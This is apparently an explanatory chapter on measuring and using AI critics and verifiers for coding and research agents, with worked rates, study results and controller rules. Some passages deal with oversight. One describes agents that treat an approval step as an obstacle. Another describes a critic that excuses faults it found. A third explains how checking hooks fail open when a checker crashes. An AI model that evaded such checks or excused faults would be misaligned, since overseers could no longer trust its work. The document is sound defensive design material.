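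Two critics with the same catch rate can differ in which patches they miss, and repeated runs reveal the difference. One might catch the same 240 of the 300 wrong patches every time. Another might have an 80% chance of catching each wrong patch on each run. If the team reviewed every patch twice and rejected those that failed either review, the consistent critic would still catch 240, while the erratic one would catch 288. If the erratic critic's false rejections were equally random, it would also reject 133 right patches instead of 70. The team can therefore measure run-to-run agreement to learn whether a second review with the same critic would change anything.

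The results should list abstentions separately from acceptances and rejections. Suppose a critic rejects 200 of the 300 wrong patches, accepts 50 and abstains on 50. If the team drops the abstentions, the catch rate appears to be 80%, when the critic caught only 66.7% of the wrong patches. The team should also count abstentions separately for right and wrong outputs. An abstention is a useful warning if the critic abstains mostly on wrong outputs, but if it abstains equally often on both, it only creates work for someone else.

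### Why to count errors by type

A single score may not show whether a critic misses errors or flags correct steps. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, had four models look for faulty steps in action sequences that people had recorded for household tasks. Human annotators had already marked where steps were unnecessary, contradictory or missing. OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of these errors, and 93% of the steps it flagged were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 found only 68% of the errors but flagged no correct steps.

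The models reliably caught errors visible in one or two steps, such as switching off a microwave that nobody had switched on, or picking up a remote control while cooking. They missed the inefficiency when a person picked up an object early and used it much later. In one false alarm, a model objected when someone setting a dinner table picked up a plate for the second time. A developer who had only the overall catch rate would not know that the critic was weak at connecting distant steps, which would matter a great deal when it reviewed a long patch in which one file depends on another.

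Those results also show why a critic needs retesting when the executor changes. When o4-mini judged plans over several rounds of revision, between 80% and 91% of its objections were correct, depending on which model revised the plans. Even when 93% of a critic's objections are correct, its false rejection rate can't be calculated from that figure alone, because the rate also depends on how many correct steps the critic reviewed.

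### Planted bugs and invented bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, came out of an early attempt to measure these errors in detail. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had trained language models to write critiques that point out errors in an answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to more realistic tasks, with larger models trained on people's ratings of their critiques. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that this was insecure because a directory with a similar name would also pass.

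The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so that the errors would be known in advance. The contractors described each bug they planted as if reporting it in a code review. They were also asked to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written each one. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any serious problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. Raters agreed with each other more when they could see the bug's description, which is a practical reason to plant errors even when natural ones are available.

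Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people making fewer comments and not knowing particular libraries. But the models also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. CriticGPT did both less often than ChatGPT, and people who edited CriticGPT's critiques did both less often still.

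Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include something false or trivial. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their program generated 28 candidate critiques and scored each by its predicted human rating plus a bonus for every passage it criticised. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which pointed out more real problems and more imaginary ones. The researchers could choose any balance between the two without retraining the critic, but they did not know which balance was best for their purpose.

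The base rate of wrong patches helps with that choice. Suppose a version of the critic in the running example flags more patches, catching 90% of wrong ones instead of 80% and rejecting 20% of right ones instead of 10%. If 300 of 1,000 patches are wrong, the change catches 30 more wrong patches and rejects 70 more right ones. If only 50 are wrong, it catches five more and rejects 95 more right ones. A setting that suits a weak executor can therefore reject far too many right patches from a strong one.

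McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT where wrong outputs were rare, using ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, other people reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. CriticGPT had therefore found serious problems that people overlooked, but about three quarters of its objections did not substantially lower the rating. The 24% is close to the 29.6% of rejections that are justified in the running example with 50 wrong patches. Some of the other objections may have been correct but minor, and persuasive critiques may have convinced some reviewers of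 problems that did not exist.

Planted bugs are not a fair sample of a model's own mistakes, so McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on natural bugs that an earlier reviewer had caught in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder for people to find, because the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already found. Neither set includes the natural mistakes that everyone missed. The same bias affects any test set that a team builds from its bug tracker.

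The choice of bugs can change which critic looks better. A version of CriticGPT without the search over candidates missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues think this happened partly because training had made CriticGPT more cautious. A developer should report results on planted and natural errors separately. If there is a record of mistakes that the executor made and people later fixed, the developer can put them back into working code to test the critic on realistic errors with known answers.

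The CriticGPT experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and mostly short pieces of code, with no multi-file projects, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current reviewers perform. The tradeoff between finding more faults and raising more false alarms still applies to any critic whose threshold for objecting can be lowered.

### Where critics are near chance

On a task with no tests and no agreed criteria, a critic may do little better than chance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 highest, and the researchers estimated that human experts would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was narrowly above chance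 and the other models were indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

Part of the difficulty is that the experts often disagreed. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. At first, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, which cleared up some simple causes, such as misreading a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals in each pair to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This produced the final 92 pairs.

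The 77% is an estimate because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the study compared scores that may have come from different researchers. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection has some force, because Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but more effort did not consistently help the other models. The benchmark measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research.

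A critic usually judges one output at a time, so a second version of the test is more relevant to this design. In that version, each model rated each proposal without seeing the alternative, and the researchers compared the two ratings. Fable 5 scored 58% at its highest effort, so seeing the proposals side by side made little difference.

Models do much better when they can try out their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the models used the results to plan the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert on each task to reach the same score (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison is loose, because choosing experiments is a different job from judging proposals and the two studies tested different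 models. But the results are consistent with the advice to give critics something they can run. A model may be excellent at research when it can correct its guesses by experiment but still be unable to predict from a written plan which project an expert would back.

A critic that performs at chance level does harm if it can reject work. In the running example, a critic that decided by coin toss would reject 150 of the 300 wrong patches and 350 of the 700 right ones. Only 30% of its rejections would be justified, the same as the share of all patches that were wrong. A developer can check a critic by comparing these two percentages. If the share of justified rejections is no higher than the share of wrong outputs, the critic is no better than chance at identifying wrong outputs, however detailed its explanations are.

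### Biases that have nothing to do with the work

Some of the models' errors in *TASTE* came from features that should not affect a judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The gain is only about three pairs, but it fits the models' explanations, which relied on the question in 42% of cases where the proposals shared a question and 5% of the others.

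Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. According to Baig and colleagues, models given examples often used crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A developer who adds labelled examples to a critic's prompt should therefore test the critic on work from new projects, where such shortcuts are less likely to give the right answer.

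Developers can look for biases like these by taking outputs with known labels, changing one feature of each that should not matter, and counting how many of the critic's verdicts change. To test whether the critic notices omissions, they remove something that does matter from each output and count how many verdicts stay the same.

| Possible failure | Test | Design response |
|---|---|---|
| Invented faults | Review outputs that are known to be right | Require a failing input or an exact passage, and check it before acting |
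| Missed omissions | Delete a required part from a right output | List the required parts in advance and ask about each one |
| Sensitivity to order | Swap the two candidates | Judge both orders, or score each candidate alone |
| Preference for length | Pad a wrong output with true but irrelevant text | Ask about specific requirements and ignore extra material |
| Trust in confident wording | Add or remove claims of success | Remove the executor's commentary and supply the test log |
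| Fixation on one part of the prompt | Run the critic with and without that part | Remove it, or give it to only one of two reviewers |

The results of Asgari and colleagues support asking about each required part, and those of *OSReward* support removing claims of success. Every fix has drawbacks, though, so the developer should measure both error rates again after each change. For example, a critic that has to supply a failing input will drop some correct objections because it cannot construct one.

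Averaging over both candidate orders does not make an unstable judge reliable. Baig and colleagues averaged every model's answers this way before scoring them, and the models whose preferences changed most with the order still tended to do worse. If a critic's preference reverses when the candidates are swapped, the controller should record an abstention instead of using the average.

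## Deciding whether the critic should block, revise or leave the output alone

Catching a wrong output helps only if the controller's next action improves the result. The controller can block the output, return it for revision, choose among several finished outputs, or deliver it and record a warning. When the critic rejects a correct output, the kind of harm depends on which of these actions the controller takes.

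| Action | What happens after a rejection | Cost if the output was right |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nobody receives the output | The user loses a right output, unless the executor can try again |
| Return for revision | The executor changes the output in response to feedback | An extra model call, and the executor may spoil the output |
| Choose among finished outputs | The controller delivers another output that the critic ranks higher | The user loses a right output only if the other one is wrong, but the system pays for several outputs |
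| Record a warning | The user receives the output along with the objection | The user's time, and some trust in later warnings |

Blocking makes sense when the harm from wrong outputs outweighs the loss of the right outputs blocked with them. In the running example, the critic rejects 310 of 1,000 patches, 240 wrong and 70 right. Blocking them is worthwhile if a wrong patch does more than 0.29 times as much harm as a right one does good (70 ÷ 240). With the better executor, the critic rejects 40 wrong patches and 95 right ones, so a wrong patch would have to do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good (95 ÷ 40).

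Blocking also does less harm when the executor can try again. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed a coding agent that resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. Blocking every patch that a model judge rated less than 50% likely to be correct lowered this to 25.1%, so the judge had rejected more than a fifth of the correct patches. The score gave no credit for blocking incorrect ones. Iyengar's planning method used no critic for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

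A warning does no direct damage if it goes to a person or a log. A warning sent to the executor mid-task is a form of revision and can do as much harm as undoing the executor's work.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that tried to predict whether agents would fail as they worked. They trained a small model on steps from earlier runs, each labelled by whether its run succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of giving a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

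The critic intervened when it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, up to three times per task. One intervention, "rollback", undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. The other, "append", left the action in place and added a message that it might lead to failure. Vasudev and colleagues tested each with the critic's raw probabilities and with adjusted ones, for four versions in total. They ran the agents on three models and tested them on 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 tasks from GAIA (a test of general assistants that involves web use and other tools) and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld.

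| Benchmark | Model | Success without critic (%) | Success with critic, worst to best version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
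| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

On HotPotQA, even the best version cut MiniMax's success rate by about 26 percentage points, while the best version for GLM made no difference. The clearest gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, which Vasudev and colleagues treat as an indication of the effect's direction rather than a precise estimate of its size.

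The damage on HotPotQA came from interrupting agents that would have answered correctly within their first two steps. One question asked which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent knew the answer at once, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered further interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A controller that kept the agent's first answer and delivered it when the steps ran out would probably have avoided much of this loss.

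Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well the agent absorbs corrections. Their results could also have a simpler explanation, that the critic raised too many false alarms in use. AUROC measures how well a critic ranks cases, but the number of false alarms also depends on the threshold. In one run of the 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without the critic, yet the critic intervened at least three times on 78, including at least 36 that Qwen had answered correctly alone. The success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions at the same rate.

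### The condition for intervening

Suppose the executor fails on a share $p$ of tasks without the critic. An intervention with recovery rate $r$ turns $pr$ of all tasks from wrong to right, and one with disruption rate $d$ turns $(1-p)d$ from right to wrong. The change in the success rate is

$$pr-(1-p)d$$

This is positive when $pr + pd > d$, or

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In that run of 100 questions, Qwen failed on 42 by itself. The critic led it to correct seven of these but spoil 11 of the 58 it had answered correctly, a net loss of four right answers. That made $r$ 16.7% and $d$ 19.0%, so the intervention would have helped only if Qwen's failure rate without the critic had exceeded 53%.

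The executor's failure rate does not by itself determine whether intervening will help. Qwen failed on 81% of the GAIA tasks, but every version of the critic lowered its score. GPT-5.6 failed on only 18.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but Tao and colleagues found that its own tests improved its results and that feedback from the official tests raised its success rate to 89.7%. The interventions on GPT-5.6 came after a finished patch had failed a test, and they gave it the test's output instead of a general warning.

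In these formulas, $r$ and $d$ cover all tasks, including those on which the critic never intervened. If a developer knows how often the critic's rejections are justified, the same reasoning works for rejected outputs alone. Let $q$ be the share of rejections that are justified, and measure $r$ and $d$ only on rejected outputs. Revision then helps if

$$q>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In the running example, 240 of the critic's 310 rejections (77.4%) are justified. If revision fixes half of the 240 wrong patches ($r$ = 0.5) and breaks a fifth of the 70 right ones ($d$ = 0.2), the threshold is 28.6%, and revision gains 120 right patches and loses 14. If $r$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.4, the threshold is 80%. Revision then gains 24 right patches and loses 28, so it does net harm even though the critic's verdicts are the same.

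The next table shows how many right and wrong patches the system delivers out of 1,000, if revised patches go out without another check.

| Treatment of rejected patches | 300 wrong at first: right / wrong delivered | 50 wrong at first: right / wrong delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver unchanged, with or without a warning | 700 / 300 | 950 / 50 |
| Block | 630 / 60 | 855 / 10 |
| Revise, $r=0.5$ and $d=0.2$ | 806 / 194 | 951 / 49 |
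| Revise, $r=0.1$ and $d=0.4$ | 696 / 304 | 916 / 84 |

With the better executor, only 29.6% of rejections are justified, just above the lower threshold. Revision now adds one correct patch, down from 106, and requires 135 extra model calls.

A developer can apply the test separately to each type of rejection. If the critic supplies an input on which the patch demonstrably gives the wrong result, $q$ is close to 100% and revision will help even when the executor often fails to find the fix. If the critic raises only a vague objection to the design, $q$ may be so low that recording a warning is better.

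### Estimating the rates in a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small pilot before a team turns on an intervention:

1. Run 50 to 100 typical tasks with the intervention off, then run the same tasks with it on.
2. Count the tasks that went from failure to success and from success to failure.
3. Divide the first count by all failures without the critic to get $r$, and the second by all successes without it to get $d$.
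4. Turn the intervention on only if $p$ exceeds $d/(r+d)$ by a safety margin.

If $d$ is greater than $r$, the executor must fail more than half the time for the intervention to help. In that case, they advise running the task several times and choosing among the finished results.

The pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen. It found $r$ to be about 12% and $d$ about 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. The failure rate was about 89%, above the threshold, so the pilot predicted a gain. The full test of 202 tasks showed a gain of 1.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the version.

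The prediction was right, but a pilot this small is weak evidence. The percentages match 16 recoveries and nine disruptions in 150 runs. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Fifty tasks can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, which would mean 13 fewer successes, but cannot confirm a gain of two or three points. The estimates also apply only to the executor and type of work in the pilot.

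Even without a critic, an agent can by chance succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. According to Vasudev and colleagues, picking the better of two unaided Qwen runs on HotPotQA would have raised success from 57% to 68%. This implies that running Qwen again would have fixed about 26% of its failures and turned about 19% of its successes into failures. A pilot should therefore include a second run without the critic, to measure how many results would change anyway.

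A more exact method is to restore the agent to the same point and continue both with and without the intervention, as *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) does. This is easy when the critic reviews finished outputs, because the developer can save each draft before the executor revises it, then have people label both versions without knowing which is which.

### When and how to intervene

Feedback that identifies the fault can raise the recovery rate. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) studied agents that made up parameter values when calling software tools. When the critic blocked a call without explanation, agents often kept guessing, and about 24% recovered. When it named the faulty parameter, 37% did. But longer feedback is not always better. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their fixed warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen's success on HotPotQA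 rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its unaided score, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. *CAST* (2026) found that executors also differ in how often they keep their original action after criticism.

The best time to intervene depends on the task. Early interruptions caused the harm on HotPotQA, so Vasudev and colleagues suggest leaving the agent alone for at least its first two steps. Waiting until after step 5 raised Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 51% to 53%. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the benefit of intervening, and with rollback it lowered success to 4.3%, below the 5.8% that Qwen reached without a critic.

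Even a perfect estimate of the risk of failure would not settle whether to intervene, because two runs can be equally likely to fail when only one can still be rescued. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this on ALFWorld by returning agents to the same point and trying each available action: continuing, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Among the points with a failure score above 0.7, handing the task over was the best action in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the scores cannot separate these two groups, because it changes the scores without reordering the cases.

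Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on what each action had achieved, instead of on whether the agent would fail. They tested it on 300 new tasks. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed 48% of tasks to the expert, GPT-5.4, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The new controller handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded. The gain was small on two question-answering benchmarks where the only intervention was having the same model check its own answer. A team can collect similar data by recording the type of each rejection and whether the revision helped, then stop requesting revisions for the types where they usually don't help.

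Such a critic would leave most work alone. *Opera* (2026) describes a system that gives coding agents written advice as they work. In nearly all settings, fewer than a third of its reviews produced a proposed note, and weaker executors received more notes. A very low rate can also mean that the critic is not working. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model running Reflexion judged all its answers correct, so the method never retried anything.

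### What retries cost in one production system

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial analysis system at the company Isotopes AI with more than 50 specialised agents. A planner sets acceptance criteria, the user approves the plan, and other agents write and run code. Critics can veto the code, the charts or the final output, and they run on different models from the agents whose work they check.

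The company examined 522 sessions with real users. The critics rejected nothing in 130 of them and intervened in the other 392. Users rejected the final result in 41 sessions, or 7.9%.

In the 392 sessions, retries used 38.6% of the credits that customers paid, adding 63% to the cost of the first attempts. The full cost of critics is higher, because the first attempts include the critics' first reviews. The 109 sessions that needed at least six extra rounds used 68% of the retry credits. Retries took 21.8% of the processing time. The added cost is modest compared with Anthropic's application-building experiment, where the three-agent system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent.

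Vijayaraghavan and colleagues claim that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. The 92.1% behind this claim includes the 130 sessions in which the critics intercepted nothing. Of the other 392 sessions, the critics resolved 351, or 89.5%.

That lower figure counts every critic rejection as an error caught, so it isn't an interception rate either. If a critic rejected good code and later approved a rewrite, the session counted as a success, even if the rewrite introduced a mistake. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false rejections, but argue that retries correct them because later attempts move towards approval. However, approval by the same critic does not show that the work is right.

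User approval was the proxy for correctness, but users miss errors too. Some faults in the company's own example would have been easy to overlook, such as invoice numbers missing from a table that otherwise looked complete. The code critic caught these, and the executor needed four attempts to extract the numbers. This was a success, though a deterministic check for empty fields could also have caught the missing numbers.

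The paper also multiplies the share of sessions needing intervention by the share of errors that escaped each layer of critics. It reports that the result, 7.8%, matches the observed 7.9%. The two figures had to match apart from rounding, because all the shares came from the same sessions:

$$\frac{392}{522}\times\frac{48}{392}\times\frac{41}{48}=\frac{41}{522}$$

The match is therefore no evidence that the layers fail independently, an assumption that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call an approximation. It also can't be used to predict what another critic would catch.

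A direct comparison with a single agent was more favourable. The full system was right in 18 of 20 trials and the single agent in six of ten. All the trials used the same accounting task, and a gap this size could be due to chance. The full system also took 4.2 minutes per trial, enough time for the single agent to make two to four attempts.

### Spending the same budget on more attempts

The natural alternative to a critic is to have the model make more attempts. Mirzaei compared methods in which a model reviews its own work with repeated sampling, which asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer, while keeping the amount of generated text equal. Across 36 comparisons, self-review was never reliably better than repeated sampling and was reliably worse in ten. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points lower than repeated sampling on school arithmetic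 and 6.3 points lower on competition mathematics. The models were small and had no outside evidence, so the result is weak evidence about critics that can run tests. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports more favorable results for revision, with further rounds continuing to correct wrong answers while spoiling few right ones.

Taking the most common answer doesn't work for long outputs such as patches, since no two are alike. A critic has to choose one instead, and its judgement can limit the benefit of generating several. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to use extra computation on SWE-bench Verified. Computation is given as a multiple of the amount used without a critic.

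| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved (%) | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 75.5 | 1.00 | 72.6 | 1.00 |
| Executor's model compares three options at every step | 75.3 | 3.35 | 72.7 | 3.99 |
| Executor's model chooses among three finished runs | 75.9 | 3.50 | 74.3 | 4.19 |
| Small trained critic compares options at under 4% of steps | 77.2 | 1.09 | 74.3 | 1.13 |
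| Perfect choice among three finished runs | 82.2 | 3.00 | 80.6 | 3.00 |

With MiniMax, a perfect choice among three runs would have added 6.7 points, but the model's actual choices added 0.4. Vasudev and colleagues advise choosing among finished runs, but their advice has the same weakness because it is based on upper bounds that assume a perfect choice. When their critic chose between a successful and a failed run, it picked the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

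The small critic in Zou and colleagues' study was much cheaper because it asked for alternatives only when the agent's proposed step looked poor. Its gains of 1.7 points are not much larger than the variation between runs, and the costs exclude running the critic. Still, the comparison is a strong argument against paying to review every step.

Another option is to generate attempts until the critic accepts one. False acceptances limit how far this can go. If an attempt is right with probability $g$, and the critic accepts a share $t$ of right attempts and $f$ of wrong ones, it accepts a share $s=gt+(1-g)f$ of all attempts. Iyengar shows that the chance of delivering a right output within $N$ attempts is

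$$\frac{gt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

In the running example, $g$ is 0.7, $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.2. The formula gives 63.0% for one attempt, 82.5% for two and 88.6% for three. More attempts cannot raise the result above 91.3%, the share of accepted patches that are right.

The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard, so it overstates the benefit of extra attempts. Llama-3-8B solved an average of 27% of a set of mathematics problems per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The figure from its actual results was 61%, because it almost never solved about a third of the problems.

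Differences in task difficulty also make outputs accepted after many attempts less trustworthy. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models generate short programs until one passed a basic test suite, then checked the accepted programs with a larger one. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where wrong programs were more likely to pass the basic tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models examined, even with no penalty for extra attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern when human experts rechecked accepted answers. A controller should therefore record how many attempts came before an acceptance, since a patch that passes on the tenth attempt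 deserves less trust than one that passes on the first.

### Spending it on a stronger executor

Stroebl and colleagues also found that a weak model, no matter how many attempts it made, often could not match one attempt by a sufficiently strong model. A larger share of the weak models' accepted programs were wrong. The models tested are old, but the limit applies whenever a strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted outputs.

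Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result. On the same kind of test, only 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, so even if a larger fraction of them pass, they make up a smaller share of all accepted programs. A developer who upgrades the executor can therefore raise the false acceptance rate of an unchanged test suite and still improve the final results.

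In the running example, the better executor produces 250 more correct patches than the old one before any critic checks them. The more successful kind of revision added 106 to the old executor's total. The better executor is therefore the better purchase if it costs no more than the old executor, the critic and the revisions combined.

A stronger model is not always the best use of a fixed budget. On the mathematics problems, always using the strongest model scored about 12 points below the best available plan on average, because the smallest budgets did not cover even one attempt by that model. On such a budget, three attempts by a small model reached 36%. On programming-contest problems, the strongest model was within about one point of the best plan.

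Iyengar tested several such rules, including always using the strongest model and always checking as much as possible, and each lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Using a small set of labelled examples to choose the plan came within 0.8 points of the best plan in every setting. A team already running a pilot to estimate $r$ and $d$ can use the same tasks to test extra attempts and a stronger executor at the same cost.

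## Turning verdicts into actions with fixed rules

Once a developer has decided which action each kind of verdict should trigger, ordinary code should carry out that decision. The executor is poorly suited to this because it is trying to finish the task. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a critic that OpenAI built to review commands from its coding agent, Codex. They warn that an agent trying to complete its task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. The critic is also poorly suited because it may excuse faults that it has found, as Rajasekaran's did. It has less opportunity to excuse them if it reports only which criteria failed and the code rejects the output whenever an essential criterion did.

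Fixed rules are also easy to test. Before any model runs, a developer can feed the controller every combination of verdicts and errors and confirm that each leads to the intended action.

Some of the judging can move into code as well. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into checks on an agent's tool calls. On a set of airline tasks, agents with these checks did about as well as agents supervised by a model that read the dialogue before each consequential action. The supervising model was called 347 times over 250 simulations, while the compiled checks needed no such calls. With a locally hosted model as supervisor, the success rate was 16 points lower than with the compiled checks.

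### Four conditions for a binding check

An agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools usually has no way to decline a task. If it makes no progress, it keeps going until something external stops it. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose a design in which such an agent either returns an answer that has passed its checks or abstains and gives the reason. Their checks must meet four conditions:

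1. **External:** the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
2. **Binding:** the controller enforces the verdict, so the executor cannot treat it as advice.
3. **Matched to one level:** each check covers one level of the specification, so a rejection shows which level to redo.
4. **Finite:** each level has a limited number of rejections, after which the system abstains and names the level that failed.

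The third condition is easiest to see in code. Suppose a user reports that timestamps lose their time zone. The plan calls for two separate edits, one to the code that writes timestamps and one to the code that reads them. An edit can pass its own tests and still break other code that relies on the old format. That fault lies in the plan, so the controller should go back to planning instead of sending the edit back to the executor for rework. If one edit fails the same check three times, the controller stops the run and reports which edit failed and why.

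Afoud and Wu tested part of this design in a very small pilot, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and five questions that each required four linked facts. They ran five versions of the agent a total of 47 times and could score 37 of those runs. The two versions without checks answered none of the questions. They hit a 12-step limit or, without that limit, continued until the model's provider cut them off. A version with deterministic checks and no planner answered correctly in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two. The second run of each question reproduced the first exactly, so this version effectively answered four of the five questions correctly.

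Deterministic checks led to eight of the nine corrections in the pilot. They rejected 24 outputs and model critics rejected three, and in both cases a third of the rejections led to a correction. The checks contributed more because they rejected more outputs, and they needed no model calls. The model critics caught an executor submitting a placeholder instead of an answer, but Afoud and Wu later wrote a check for this in three lines of code. They recommend running a model critic during development and turning each recurring catch into code. The critic can then be reserved for questions that code cannot answer, such as whether a source supports a claim.

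The pilot does not show that the checks caused the improvement. The versions with checks also had loop controls, including one that blocked identical repeated actions, and this control alone might have prevented the endless runs.

The pilot does show why a budget for attempts matters. One model critic rejected all five plans it saw because no plan could guarantee what a search would return. The executor could never have satisfied that objection, but after a fixed number of attempts the controller stopped planning and had the agent answer the question directly. The pilot also had no check on whether the steps of a plan fitted together. When the agent followed plans that only deterministic checks had reviewed, it answered one question in ten runs. In one of these runs, the second step found the wrong person and the agent went on to research that person. Every later answer passed the checks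 because it was of the right type and appeared in a source.

### A rule for every result

The controller needs a rule for each thing that can come back from a critic, including nothing at all.

| Critic's result | Controller's next step | If that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Confirm that the required evidence exists and applies to this version of the output, then deliver it | Record an abstention |
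| Reject | Block, revise or warn, as decided in advance for this type of fault | Stop at the round limit and report the fault |
| Abstain | Supply the missing evidence or run another check | Send the output to a person |
| Malformed answer | Save the raw text and ask once more with the same input | Record an abstention |
| Timeout or service error | Retry once | Record an abstention and alert the operator |

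This table is fail-closed, which means that an error in the checking process, such as a timeout, never counts as permission to proceed. It doesn't count as a rejection either, because a rejection requires the executor to change something, and a check that timed out hasn't identified anything to change.

Some systems use the opposite rule. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of agents that hand work to each other, an unreadable verdict from the model checker counted as no objection. Developers can also adopt this rule by accident. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach their own checking scripts, called hooks. According to an earlier version of its documentation, a script blocks an action by exiting with code 2, while any other error code lets the action continue. A critic that crashed with code 1 would have let the action through. According to Anthropic's current reference,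 execution also continues when a hook calls an external tool that fails or is not connected. A developer who wants a fail-closed check has to catch such errors and turn them into a block.

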